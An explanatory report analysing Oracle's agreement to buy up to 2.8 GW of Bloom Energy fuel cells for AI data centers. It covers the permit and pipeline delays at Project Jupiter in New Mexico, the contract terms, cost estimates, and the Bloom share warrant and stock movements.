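# Oracle's agreement to buy up to 2.8 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells for AI data centers

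## Oracle, Bloom Energy and the electricity that AI data centers need

Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company, plans to buy up to 2.8 gigawatts (GW) of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, a Silicon Valley manufacturer, to power artificial intelligence (AI) data centers in the United States. A fuel cell turns fuel and oxygen into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning the fuel. Bloom Energy (2026) announced the plan on April 13, 2026. The two companies had signed a master services agreement, a contract that sets terms for later orders without necessarily committing the buyer to place them all. They already had 1.2 GW under contract.

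Two weeks later Oracle (2026) assigned up to 2.45 GW to a single site, Project Jupiter, an AI data center campus under construction in Doña Ana County in southern New Mexico. That is seven-eighths of the 2.8 GW maximum, so whether the deal delivers power depends largely on this site. At the start of December 2026, the campus had some buildings up but no pipeline to supply the fuel cells with natural gas and no air permit for them.

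### What Oracle sells, and why OpenAI matters to it

Oracle became known for databases and other business software. Its cloud division, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, rents out machines in Oracle's data centers so that customers don't have to buy their own. AI companies mostly rent racks of specialized chips, which they use to train models and then answer users' requests. The rental includes electricity, so Oracle can't rent out the chips until it has power for them, even if the building is finished.

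Oracle's building program is so large because of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to Ashraf, in *Oracle Denies Data Center Delay Report After Shares Slide*, the two companies signed a $300 billion contract in September 2025, and Oracle agreed to build data centers with a total capacity of 4.5 GW. That is about $67 billion per gigawatt over the life of the contract. Prior (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Issues Force Majeure Warning*, put Oracle's AI backlog, the orders it has signed but not yet delivered, at $664 billion. If that figure is right and includes the whole OpenAI contract, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the backlog.

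Investors have already reacted to doubts about the schedule. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Oracle was moving the completion of data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Oracle's shares had slid, according to Ashraf's headline, by the time a company spokesperson told Reuters that no site was late.

When Bloom and Oracle announced the fuel-cell agreement, they mentioned only Oracle projects in the US, not OpenAI. The agreement is linked to OpenAI through Project Jupiter, which Prior describes as a campus for OpenAI. Oracle will not own the campus and calls itself the "proud tenant" in its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026). But BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the lease told Reuters that Oracle is responsible for securing the site's power.

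### Bloom Energy before the AI boom

KR Sridhar, an aerospace engineer, worked with NASA on ways to turn carbon dioxide into oxygen so that people might one day breathe on Mars. In 2001 he cofounded a fuel-cell company, Ion America, which became Bloom Energy five years later. *Bloom Energy’s stock is up 1,000% in a year* (Blum, 2025) reports that the company needed seven years to develop its first commercial cells and another decade to lower their cost and raise their efficiency.

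Bloom makes solid oxide fuel cells, which have a ceramic electrolyte (the layer between the fuel side and the air side) and operate above 800 degrees Celsius. They can run on natural gas, biogas or hydrogen. Bloom sells the cells in modular systems, so a customer can make a plant bigger by adding more systems.

Bloom's early buyers were large companies willing to pay extra for cleaner power, including Google, Walmart, eBay and FedEx. Hospitals, colleges, chip factories and utilities also use its systems. Bloom was supplying data centers well before ChatGPT. Equinix, which runs data centers for other companies, has worked with Bloom for a decade and now has more than 100 megawatts (MW) of its fuel cells, according to POWER Magazine's *Bloom Energy and Equinix* (2026). Sridhar told Blum that he had data centers in mind from the beginning, but the rapid growth came only after ChatGPT's launch.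 By October 2025, Bloom also had deals with the utility American Electric Power and with Brookfield Asset Management, whose partnership with Bloom was worth $5 billion.

Bloom went public in 2018 and kept losing money for years afterward. Its net loss was roughly $300 million in 2023 and $29 million in 2024, and it lost another $66 million in the first half of 2025. Sridhar responded that Bloom had done its heavy investing over the previous two decades and would need to invest less from then on.

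In July 2025, when its work with Oracle began, Bloom Energy (2025) reported 1.5 GW of fuel cells across more than 1,200 installations worldwide, with over 400 MW of its total deployments powering data centers. Oracle's 2.8 GW would be nearly double everything Bloom had deployed by then. The average installation was about 1.25 MW at most, and Project Jupiter would be almost 2,000 times as large. Because the systems are modular, building a giant plant is partly a matter of repeating a small one many times, so Bloom's record is somewhat relevant. It is less relevant to gas supply and permits, since fuel cells for an office building hardly test either.

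### Megawatts, gigawatts and megawatt-hours

Power is the rate at which a machine produces or uses electricity, and engineers measure it in watts. A megawatt is a million watts; a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time. Utilities count it in megawatt-hours (MWh), and one megawatt-hour is what a 1 MW generator makes in an hour at full output. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW plant that runs flat out all year makes

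1,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 8,760,000 MWh,

or 8.76 million MWh.

One gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 US households at any one time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Agrees to Buy Power From Bloom for AI Data Centers* (2026). That is 1.33 kilowatts per household, averaged over day and night. Blum equates Bloom's 1.5 GW with 1.2 million homes, which implies 1.25 kilowatts each. On either basis, 2.8 GW would match the use of a little over two million homes. These comparisons are rough and assume that the fuel cells run at full output.

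A fuel cell plant that powers a data center usually delivers less energy than its capacity would allow. Capacity is the power the plant could produce if every unit ran at its rating, while the energy it delivers depends on how much the data center draws from hour to hour. For example, if 1 GW of fuel cells serves a campus whose demand averages 700 MW, they produce 6.13 million MWh over a year, compared with 8.76 million at full output.

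Both headline figures in the Oracle deal, 2.8 GW and 2.45 GW, are capacities, and the companies gave no amount of energy in megawatt-hours in their April announcements. Oracle described the 2.45 GW at Project Jupiter as installed capacity, which is the combined rated output of all units on the site, including any spares, and can exceed the power that the campus uses. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) describes 2.45 GW as the power that the campus will draw. The real draw is probably lower, because a site without grid backup has good reason to keep spare units.

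For similar reasons, subtracting Oracle's 2.8 GW of fuel cells from the 4.5 GW of data centers it has agreed to provide OpenAI would not show how much of that capacity lacks power. The 2.8 GW is generating capacity, which may include spares and may serve other customers.

### Grid power and on-site power

A large user normally buys its electricity from the public grid. The developer asks the local utility for a connection, and the utility's engineers study whether the existing lines, substations and power plants can handle the new load. If they can't, the utility works out what it must build and who will pay, and regulators may have to approve the plan before construction starts. The whole process, from the study to the finished connection, is called interconnection. Other large users and new power plants are waiting for the same engineers and often the same equipment, so a developer can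 finish a building long before the utility can supply it with power.

On-site power, generated at the data center itself, avoids that queue. Its main attraction is speed. Marina Domingues, an analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy, told Blum that data center developers want reliable power and want it now, which is harder to provide. Blum wrote that fuel cells could "hypothetically" bring a data center online in months instead of years. Bloom did get one system running for Oracle in 55 days, but that single project is not comparable to a 2.45 GW campus.

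Sridhar argues for on-site power on different grounds, saying that no city's distribution network can handle loads as large as those AI will bring. He has a financial interest in this argument because he sells fuel cells. The argument is also about cities, so it doesn't directly apply to Project Jupiter, which is on industrial land in the desert.

Oracle's public argument has focused on electricity bills. Before it chose fuel cells, Oracle planned to run Project Jupiter on two gas-fired microgrids, which are local networks of generators and loads that can run without the public grid. In *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*, Pitcock (2026) argued on Oracle's behalf that a campus with its own supply would not affect residents' bills. Oracle also promised to pay all of the project's energy costs, and it repeated that promise when it switched to fuel cells.

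However, a developer that leaves the grid has to do the utility's work of finding fuel, getting permission for emissions and keeping enough spare equipment to cover breakdowns. Elham Akhavan, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, told Blum that fuel cells had gone from being the backup to being the primary power source, with the grid as the backup. Project Jupiter is designed to go further, with fuel cells supplying all of the campus's power independently of the grid. Oracle therefore avoided the wait for a grid connection but had to wait for a gas pipeline and an air permit.

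### Timeline, July 2025 to December 2026

- July 24, 2025: Bloom Energy announces its first work for Oracle and promises on-site power for an entire data center within 90 days.
- October 30, 2025: Bloom announces the terms of a warrant for Oracle, a right to buy Bloom's shares at a fixed price until a set date.
- Early March 2026: Oracle writes to New Mexico's Environment Department in support of air permits for Project Jupiter's gas-fired microgrids.
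- April 9, 2026: Bloom issues the warrant.
- April 13, 2026: Bloom and Oracle announce the master services agreement for up to 2.8 GW.
- April 27, 2026: Oracle announces that up to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells will replace the gas turbines and diesel generators in the plan for Project Jupiter.
- Early June 2026: The public review of the new permit application begins, according to Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026).
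- July 2026: The State Land Office rejects an application by the pipeline company Energy Transfer for the 17-mile gas line to the campus, as Oladimeji (2026) reports in *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*.
- August 14, 2026: Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, reports that the pipeline has slipped to February 2027 after two refusals by the state; the earlier date was August 15, 2026.
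- September 17, 2026: The New Mexico Supreme Court unanimously lifts a stay, or court-ordered pause, on the air permit, according to Salas (2026), in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*.
- September 24, 2026: News breaks that Oracle has sent the campus's developer, a unit of the asset manager Blue Owl, a force majeure notice over possible power delays. Such a notice invokes a contract clause that can excuse or delay a party's duties after events outside its control. Oracle says the same day that the project is on schedule.
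- October 8, 2026: Bloomberg reports that Oracle may bring gas to the campus by truck, as Nexithon Technologies relates.
- October 19, 2026: Construction of the microgrid has yet to begin, reports Gentin (2026), in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*.
- October 21, 2026: Bowling (2026), in *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December*, reports a hearing date of December 7.
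- November 5, 2026: News outlets report that the developer and the Environment Department have jointly asked to postpone the hearing. The developer has also waived a November 23 deadline for the state's decision, writes Willis (2026), in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline*. It is the first time the developers have sought a delay, according to Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, and the buildings already on the site still have no power.

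## What Oracle has committed to buy

Oracle may never buy the full 2.8 GW. Even the contract for the first 1.2 GW may be with a financing company that buys the equipment for Oracle to use. Oracle and Bloom did not disclose a price, cancellation terms or a list of sites. Bloom's accounts and its managers' remarks to investors provide some of the missing details.

### The wording of the April announcement

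Bloom Energy wrote that Oracle "intends to procure up to 2.8 gigawatts" from it under the master services agreement. This wording describes a plan, and it would still be accurate if Oracle bought far less than 2.8 GW. The announcement's legal notice lists "intend" among the words that mark forward-looking statements, which are predictions that a company warns may not come true.

Some news coverage made the plan sound firmer. Fierce Network headlined its article *Oracle commits to up to 2.8GW of Bloom's fuel cell power*, although the article itself repeats Bloom's phrase "intends to procure". Bloomberg Law reported that Oracle had "agreed to purchase as much as 2.8 gigawatts".

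"Up to 2.8 GW" sets a maximum but no minimum. A framework contract can include a minimum, for example by charging the buyer a fee for ordering too little, but the companies didn't mention one. They said "an initial 1.2 GW" was under contract "as part of this agreement", so the 2.8 GW includes that amount. Oracle may order the remaining 1.6 GW later or not at all.

"Contracted" is the strongest word in the announcement, but it is vague. Firm obligations usually come from later orders, often called statements of work, which set quantities, prices and delivery dates. Bloom already had such orders from Oracle in 2025. The revenue note in Bloom's annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Revenue Recognition*, mentions "executed statements of work with the key hyperscaler" (one of the largest cloud companies) in a passage about Oracle. Bloom deducted the cost of Oracle's share warrant from revenue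 in proportion to the work it had completed. By the end of 2025 it had deducted $15.9 million of an estimated $55.9 million, so it had met about 28% of its product and installation obligations under those orders. In April the companies didn't say whether the 2025 orders count toward the 1.2 GW.

Bloom described deployment of the 1.2 GW as "underway and continuing into next year". Bloomberg Law took this to mean that Oracle's projects would use the capacity in 2026 and 2027. That is a reasonable reading, but Bloom didn't promise to finish by the end of 2027. "Deployment" can also mean shipping or installing the fuel cells, which can't generate power until they have a gas supply.

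### Who owns the fuel cells

Bloom's annual report calls Oracle a "customer's customer", which suggests that another company buys the fuel cells and then supplies Oracle with electricity or with the use of the equipment. The announcement gives the impression that Oracle buys them directly from Bloom. The phrase appears in the annual report because accounting rules treat a warrant given to a buyer as a discount on the sale, so Bloom had to record who was receiving it.

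That company is probably a joint venture between Bloom and Brookfield. In *Bloom's Big Lie*, Daldrup, Patel and colleagues traced $862 million of Bloom's $2.02 billion revenue in 2025 to ventures that the two companies had set up only that August. Bloom owns 9.9% of one venture and 15% of another. These figures come from Bloom's own filings, but the article's conclusions need some caution because a fund affiliated with its publisher, Hunterbrook Media, had bet that Bloom's shares would fall. One of the ventures is named ORC HoldCo, which resembles Oracle's stock ticker, ORCL, though a name is weak evidence.

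Bloom's later accounts more strongly suggest that a Brookfield venture buys at least some of the equipment for Oracle's projects. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Bloom Energy (2026) listed a new $306.5 million asset for shares promised to a "customer's customer" and labeled it a related-party item. A related party is a person or company with close ties to the one reporting, such as a venture that it partly owns. Bloom had issued Oracle's warrant in April, so the asset almost certainly represents that warrant.

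"Contracted" could therefore mean that the venture buys the fuel cells and Oracle pays the venture under a separate contract. That contract might bind Oracle as tightly as a direct purchase would, because a financier would normally want a long-term commitment to pay before buying hundreds of megawatts of equipment. But Oracle might owe nothing until it receives power, or be able to end the contract for a fee.

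Google is buying power from a Bloom plant in Wyoming without owning the plant. ServerNews' *Google заключила 20-летний договор на закупку 702 МВт энергии топливных элементов Bloom* (2026) reports that Google signed a 20-year contract for 702 MW with Cheyenne Fuel Cell. American Electric Power (AEP) owns 92% of the company, and funds advised by Basalt Infrastructure Partners own the rest. Before that contract, Daldrup and colleagues had described an AEP fuel cell order, apparently for the same area, backed by an unnamed hyperscaler that could walk away by paying AEP's costs so far plus roughly 10%. A customer can therefore back a multibillion-dollar order without committing to pay for all of it, though nothing published in April shows that Oracle has a similar exit.

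It is also unclear who will install and maintain the fuel cells. Bloom sells both services, but its list of business risks in July included a move toward a "consult only" approach to installation, particularly at large sites. Bloom would then advise while someone else did the construction. Maintenance can be a looser commitment than the purchase, because Bloom's customers can generally end their service contracts once a year, according to Daldrup and colleagues.

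### What happens if a site is not ready

Bloom's managers told investors on the second-quarter earnings call that the company is protected against delays because it can move equipment to other projects and financiers have to take delivery, according to Statementdog's *Bloom Energy Corporation (BE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). They added that Bloom's 2026 forecast didn't depend on any single project.

These terms are more reassuring for Bloom's shareholders than for anyone waiting for power at an Oracle site. If a financier must take delivery, Bloom can record a sale while the fuel cells sit unused. If Bloom can move the equipment, fuel cells built for one campus may end up at another company's data center. Bloom's revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much power Oracle has received. Site delays can still slow sales, since Bloom bases part of its forecast on when customers expect their sites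 to be ready, as Dolphin Research's *BE (Trans)* (2026) notes.

Bloom Energy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on the day of the announcement, describes and attaches only the warrant, not the master services agreement. It therefore leaves the most important questions open, such as whether Oracle must pay for the 1.2 GW if a campus has no gas. The omission isn't suspicious in itself, because US companies generally don't have to use this form to report contracts made in the ordinary course of business, such as Bloom's fuel cell sales.

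### What the equipment could cost

Bloom's past sales and one large order give a rough price per kilowatt. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so $1,000 per kilowatt is $1 billion per gigawatt.

Bloom's product revenue in 2025 was $1,531 million. Daldrup and colleagues cite analysts' estimates that it deployed 0.7 to 0.8 GW that year. Using the midpoint,

$1,531 million ÷ 750,000 kW ≈ $2,040 per kW.

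This price is probably too low for new equipment, because the 0.7 to 0.8 GW includes modules that replaced aging ones at existing plants. Customers mostly pay for replacements through service contracts, and Bloom doesn't count those payments as product revenue. The investment bank TD Cowen estimates replacements at about 300 MW a year. Excluding them leaves about 450 MW of new capacity and raises the price to $3,400 per kilowatt.

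Forecasts for 2026 give a similarly wide range of prices. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Bloom's revenue forecast at the time, $3.4 billion to $3.8 billion, implied shipments of 1.7 to 1.9 GW, or $2,000 of revenue per kilowatt. Products brought in about 87% of Bloom's revenue in the first half of 2026, so the equipment alone would cost around $1,750 per kilowatt. SemiAnalysis must have assumed a price, though, because it calculated shipments from revenue. Other analysts expected shipments closer to 1 GW, which would put the price above $3,000 per kilowatt.

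AEP's order is a useful check because it has a stated value, $2.65 billion. If the order was for the Wyoming plant and covered exactly 702 MW, AEP paid about $3,775 per kilowatt. If the plant includes spare units, the order covered more than 702 MW and the price per kilowatt was lower.

| Basis of the estimate | Price per kW | 1.2 GW | 2.8 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's shipments for 2026 | $1,750 | $2.1 billion | $4.9 billion |
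| Bloom's 2025 sales, with replacements | $2,040 | $2.4 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Bloom's 2025 sales, without replacements | $3,400 | $4.1 billion | $9.5 billion |
| AEP's order, if it was for 702 MW | $3,775 | $4.5 billion | $10.6 billion |

The estimates above $3,000 deserve more weight, because they use both the price and the capacity of new equipment. Oracle may have negotiated a discount for its larger order. A fair guess is $3 billion to $4.5 billion for the contracted 1.2 GW and $7 billion to $10.5 billion for the full 2.8 GW.

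Those sums leave out gas, maintenance and most of the installation work. Maintenance could cost more than the equipment. Daldrup and colleagues report that Bloom's backlog of about $20 billion consists of $14 billion in future service and $6 billion in products. Even so, the fuel cells are a small part of the cost of an AI campus. At AEP's price, 2.45 GW would cost about $9.2 billion, less than 6% of the $165 billion that Stan gives for Project Jupiter. Their price is therefore unlikely to stop Oracle from ordering the rest.

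The estimates also help with a dispute about how firm Bloom's orders are. Daldrup and colleagues compare the $20 billion backlog with $492.6 million of remaining performance obligations, which is revenue from signed contracts for work not yet done. They treat the smaller figure as the binding part of the backlog. That goes too far, because Bloom says in its annual report that it leaves out contracts expected to last a year or less, and a company that can install fuel cells within months may have many of those. The figure is also dated March 31, 2026, two weeks before Bloom announced the Oracle agreement.

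Even at the lowest price in the table, 1.2 GW would be worth more than four times $492.6 million. So at the end of March, most of the 1.2 GW was unsigned, already delivered, in short contracts that Bloom doesn't have to count, or subject to conditions that kept it out of the total. Bloom warned in July that its backlog might not all become revenue.

### How much is for Project Jupiter

When Oracle assigned up to 2.45 GW to Project Jupiter, it described this capacity as part of the partnership that it and Bloom had already announced. If Jupiter takes the full amount and the 2.8 GW limit stays in place, the remainder for all other sites is

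2.80 GW − 2.45 GW = 0.35 GW.

No more than 0.35 GW of the contracted capacity could then go to other sites. The rest would have to be for Jupiter:

1.20 GW − 0.35 GW = 0.85 GW.

In that case, at least 71% of the capacity under contract in April depends on a campus that does not yet have gas or an air permit. The companies have not confirmed this share, which is inferred from their maximum figures. It falls quickly if Jupiter takes less.

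| Jupiter's share of the 2.8 GW | Left for other sites | Minimum contracted capacity for Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.45 GW | 0.35 GW | 0.85 GW |
| 2.0 GW | 0.8 GW | 0.4 GW |
| 1.6 GW or less | 1.2 GW or more | none |

The companies' statements about sites are hard to reconcile with a contract that is mostly for Jupiter. On April 13 Bloom said the 1.2 GW was "now deploying across Oracle projects in the US", and an Oracle executive mentioned customers across the country. At that point Oracle's public plan for Jupiter still relied on gas turbines, and Gentin found that work on the campus's microgrid hadn't begun by mid-October. Any fuel cells Bloom was installing in April must have been going to other sites.

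Oracle has at least one site with Bloom fuel cells besides the one in New Mexico. In *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！*, a Chinese report on Bloom's October earnings call, 董 quotes Sridhar as saying that the companies' first project was in Utah. That 55-day installation came before the master services agreement and may not count toward the 2.8 GW.

Several explanations could reconcile the statements with the arithmetic. Oracle may have been negotiating the switch at Jupiter when Bloom announced the 1.2 GW, and Bloom may have counted factory work for the campus as deployment. Jupiter may need much less than 2.45 GW, in which case most of the contracted capacity could be for other sites. Or the two companies may raise the limit if Oracle needs more elsewhere. The first explanation seems quite likely, since Oracle could hardly have arranged such a large change in two weeks. But it explains only why the contract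 might include Jupiter, not how much of the 1.2 GW was for the campus.

At least 1.25 GW of Jupiter's planned 2.45 GW maximum was not under contract when Bloom announced the agreement, even if all 1.2 GW of contracted fuel cells were for that campus. Oracle or its financier would need to place more orders to reach the maximum.

### Changes since April

When Oracle assigned the 2.45 GW to Jupiter two weeks later, it didn't say that the contracted amount had grown. In July, Daldrup and colleagues were still using the 1.2 GW figure. Bloom didn't name Oracle or update the figure in its second-quarter results, released on July 28. Sridhar said in those results that all the major US hyperscalers had "validated and approved" Bloom's systems for their AI data centers. That doesn't show that Oracle had ordered more, because a company can approve a product without ordering it.

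The schedule may be slower than the April announcement suggested, based on the accounts in the same release. Bloom's sales to all related parties fell from $373.3 million in the first quarter to $2.8 million in the second, although its total revenue rose. If Brookfield ventures buy the fuel cells for Oracle's projects, Bloom recorded almost no sales for Oracle that quarter. But other financiers may have bought some of the fuel cells, and Oracle's contractors may have been installing units that Bloom had sold earlier.

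The $306.5 million asset for Oracle's warrant supports the same conclusion. Bloom listed $91.0 million of it as current, meaning it expected to use up that part within a year, and the other $215.5 million as long-term. If Bloom still charges the warrant's cost against revenue as it delivers equipment, it expected to deliver about 30% of the remaining equipment by mid-2027 and the rest later. For a contract limited to 1.2 GW, most of the deliveries would then come in the second half of 2027 or later. If Bloom is spreading the cost over the full 2.8 GW, 30% would be about 0.8 GW, which is much closer to the schedule the companies gave in April.

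## The share warrant and Bloom's stock price

Four days before the companies announced the 2.8 GW agreement, Bloom gave Oracle a warrant to buy about 3.5 million Bloom shares at a fixed price. Oracle exercised it within a month and received shares worth about $626 million. The warrant made the fuel cells cheaper for Oracle, but it didn't require Oracle to order any.

### Why a supplier gives a customer a warrant

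A warrant can give a customer a discount without using the supplier's cash. If the supplier's shares rise above the exercise price, the customer can buy them for less than they are worth, and the gain offsets part of its equipment bill. Otherwise, the customer lets the warrant lapse. The supplier's existing shareholders bear the cost of the discount, because each new share reduces their portion of the company.

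The supplier may also want a famous customer whose name will attract others. When Bloom Energy promised the warrant in October 2025, it wrote that "this investment" would strengthen the partnership and speed the adoption of its fuel cells in large AI data centers. Oracle paid no cash for the shares in the end, although "investment" suggests that it would put money into Bloom.

Suppliers often make a customer's warrant vest, or become usable, in stages as the customer places orders. But Bloom's warrant was fully vested when Oracle received it, so Oracle could have exercised it without ordering another fuel cell. The warrant is therefore no evidence that Oracle will buy the full 2.8 GW.

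### The terms

Bloom promised the warrant on October 28, 2025, and set the exercise price at that day's closing price, $113.28. The warrant covered up to 3,531,073 shares, about 1.3% of those outstanding at the end of 2025. Exercising all of it for cash would have cost

3,531,073 × $113.28 = $399,999,949.

The total is $51 short of $400 million, so the companies almost certainly chose a $400 million stake first and then calculated the number of shares. Some news reports mention the $400 million without explaining that it is what Oracle would have had to pay for the shares, not the value of the warrant.

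The companies still had to negotiate the final document, and Bloom Energy issued the warrant only on April 9, 2026. It was due to expire six months later, on October 9. The exercise price stayed at its October 2025 level, but the shares had risen well above it by April, so the warrant was already valuable when Oracle received it.

Oracle could pay the exercise price in cash or choose a cashless exercise, in which Bloom would withhold enough shares to cover that price and give Oracle the rest. Oracle couldn't transfer the warrant without Bloom's consent, but it could sell the shares it received, subject to securities laws.

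### What Oracle gained

The gain from exercising the whole warrant is the number of shares multiplied by the difference between the market price and the exercise price. At a market price of $200, it is

3,531,073 × ($200 − $113.28) ≈ $306 million.

Bloom's shares rose 15% to nearly $203 after the April 13 announcement, giving Oracle a paper gain of $316 million, Benzinga reported, citing CNBC. More than $90 million of that gain came from the 15% rise.

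Oracle made a cashless exercise of the warrant on May 1 instead of waiting for October, and received 1,905,433 shares, according to Willis in *Oracle got Bloom warrant valued at $251.6 million*. Bloom then issued Oracle another 248,798 shares, which it valued at $72.3 million, as an incentive for the cashless exercise. That valuation implies a share price of about $291, so all the shares were worth about $626 million.

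The extra shares look like a bonus, but they probably weren't. If the market price is P, a cashless exercise yields

3,531,073 × (1 − $113.28 ÷ P) shares.

The size of the first batch of shares implies a price of only about $246. At $290.60, the formula gives 2.15 million shares, almost exactly the total that Oracle received. The warrant's terms may have used an average of earlier, lower prices, with the extra shares making up the difference. Oracle gained about as much as it would have by paying $400 million in cash for all 3.53 million shares.

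Bloom gave up that $400 million but issued about 1.4 million fewer shares. It could afford to because it had about $2.5 billion in cash at the end of March. In Bloomberg's *Bloom CEO Has No Plans to Sell Shares After AI Investor Run-up* (2026), Sridhar said that Bloom could recover the cost of a new factory in six months through sales and didn't need to raise capital.

Oracle would probably have gained less by waiting. On October 16, a week after the expiry date, Bloom's stock was up 157% for the year (Moadel, 2026, *Bloom Energy Is Up 157% in 2026*). The shares began the year at about $87, so they would have been trading at about $224. The table compares the gain at several share prices with the estimated value of the orders, which is $3 billion to $4.5 billion for 1.2 GW and $7 billion to $10.5 billion for 2.8 GW.

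| Date in 2026 | Share price | Oracle's gain | Share of 1.2 GW order value | Share of 2.8 GW order value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 13, before the announcement | about $176 | $220 million | 5–7% | 2–3% |
| After the announcement | about $203 | $316 million | 7–11% | 3–5% |
| May 1, when Oracle exercised | about $291 | $626 million | 14–21% | 6–9% |
| October 16, a week after expiry | about $224 | $390 million | 9–13% | 4–6% |

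If Oracle buys only the first 1.2 GW, its gain from exercising the warrant amounts to a large discount. Bloom valued the warrant at $251.6 million when it issued it, or 6% to 8% of the value of 1.2 GW. Bloom's shares later rose, which made the discount larger than the company had planned.

Oracle has probably sold its Bloom shares. Willis reports that Oracle listed "selling our … Bloom Energy warrants" among the one-time events in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended on May 31. Neither company has disclosed the proceeds. If Oracle did sell all the shares, it no longer profits when Bloom's stock rises, and the warrant gives it no reason to order the remaining 1.6 GW.

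### How Bloom accounts for the warrant

Under US accounting rules, Bloom subtracts the warrant's value from its revenue, as it would any other discount. If a company sells equipment for $100 million and gives the buyer a warrant worth $5 million, it reports $95 million of revenue. The same rule applies when the warrant goes to a customer's customer, such as Oracle.

Bloom had to keep estimating the warrant's value until it issued the warrant. At the end of 2025, Bloom's shares were below the exercise price of $113.28, so exercising the warrant would have lost money. Bloom still valued it at $55.9 million, because the stock was volatile and had a fair chance of rising above that price within six months. When Bloom issued the warrant, its value was 4.5 times as high. Fixing the exercise price in October but issuing the warrant in April added almost $200 million to the amount Bloom will have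 to deduct from revenue.

Bloom Energy deducted $15.9 million in 2025, reversed $3.1 million of that in the first quarter of 2026, and deducted another $5.0 million in the second. The reversal is odd because the warrant was almost certainly gaining value. Bloom most likely expected more orders from Oracle, which made the work it had already done a smaller part of the total.

These entries total about $18 million, or 5.5% of the $323.9 million combined value Bloom assigned to the warrant and the extra shares. The rest makes up nearly all of the $306.5 million asset on Bloom's June balance sheet.

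The 5.5% is also a clue to how much equipment Bloom has delivered. If Bloom still spreads the cost in proportion to completed work, it had done about 5.5% of the work for Oracle by June 30. That would be about 0.07 GW if the cost is spread over 1.2 GW, or 0.15 GW if it is spread over the full 2.8 GW. This rough estimate relies on a few accounting entries, but either figure is small for a 1.2 GW deployment that Bloom had described as underway in April.

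### Bloom's share price from April to December 2026

| Date | Share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 13 | about $176 | Last price before investors reacted to the Oracle agreement |
| After the announcement | about $203 | 15% rise |
| May 1 | about $291 | Oracle exercises the warrant |
| June 30 | about $302 | End of a half-year in which the stock rose 247% |
| July 28 | $168.85 | Just before the second-quarter results |
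| July 31 | $205.81 | Three days after the results |
| October 16 | about $224 | Six days before the third-quarter results |
| November 23 | $170.59 | After a month of falls |
| December 3 | above $190 | Partial recovery |

Nicholas Amicucci, an analyst at Evercore ISI, told Bloomberg Law that the Oracle agreement was "a clear signal" that demand from the largest AI data centers was turning into gigawatt-scale business. On this view, the agreement appealed to investors partly because other cloud companies might follow. Moadel was still crediting the Oracle contract for the stock's rise in October.

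The shares peaked at $351.28, according to Google Finance's *Bloom Energy Corp*, then lost more than half their value by July 28. On July 8 Hunterbrook published a report by Daldrup and colleagues. According to Webull (2026), it alleged that Bloom was getting scandium oxide, a critical fuel cell material, from Chinese suppliers through intermediaries, despite its denials. Bloom Energy (2026) replied the next day that it didn't depend on China to expand its supply. Shareholders then brought a class action covering the period up to July 8. Glancy Law's *Bloom Energy Corporation* (2026) advertises the suit to potential plaintiffs.

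Strong second-quarter results brought some buyers back. Revenue was $1.07 billion, above analysts' forecasts of $814 million, according to Associated Press' *Bloom Energy* (2026). The shares rose 22% in three days. The bank Mizuho upgraded the stock on July 30 but lowered its price target to $242.

News broke on Thursday, September 24, that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice over Project Jupiter. The following Monday, Bloom's shares fell 8.7%. StockStory's *Why Bloom Energy (BE) Shares Are Sliding Today* (2026) attributes the fall to renewed worries about Bloom's reliance on a few customers and about the project's financing. It also mentions rising Treasury yields, which were pulling down technology stocks, and a deadline that day in the class action. Investors had been able to react to the notice since Thursday, so it probably doesn't explain all of Monday's fall.

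Sridhar reminded worried investors that Bloom's equipment is "fungible" and can go to other customers (Scott, 2026, *Bloom Energy (NYSE: BE) CEO Dismisses Oracle Force Majeure Fears*). By mid-October the shares were above their end-of-July price, so the notice seems to have done no lasting damage to the stock.

A longer decline followed the third-quarter results on October 22. Bloom beat profit forecasts and raised its revenue forecast for the year, but its operations used $27.1 million more cash than they brought in, according to EconoTimes' *Bloom Energy Reports $27.1 Million Q3 Cash Outflow Despite Earnings Beat* (2026). Moadel (2026) reported in *Bloom Energy Is Down 26% in a Month* that the stock had fallen 26% in a month by November 16. It fell for seven straight days through November 20, then rose as much as 19% during trading on November 23, according to Jadeja's *Bloom Energy Revenue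 Jumped 138%* (2026).

The cash outflow and the early-November request to postpone Project Jupiter's permit hearing may have worried investors, but neither clearly explains the slide. By December 3 the stock was again up more than 120% for the year, according to *Bloom Energy Is Up Over 120% This Year. Can It Keep Running?* (Jadeja, 2026).

### What a one-day price move can show

A sharp move right after an announcement suggests that the news surprised investors, but Bloom's stock often moves sharply anyway. When Bloom valued the warrant, it assumed annual volatility of 96.2%. Dividing by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of

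96.2% ÷ √252 ≈ 6.1%.

If Bloom's daily price moves followed a bell curve, the stock would rise or fall by at least 8.7% about one trading day in seven, so the fall on September 28 was fairly ordinary. A move of 15% would happen only about three times a year, which makes the rise in April better evidence of a reaction to the news. These frequencies are approximate because real share prices have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts.

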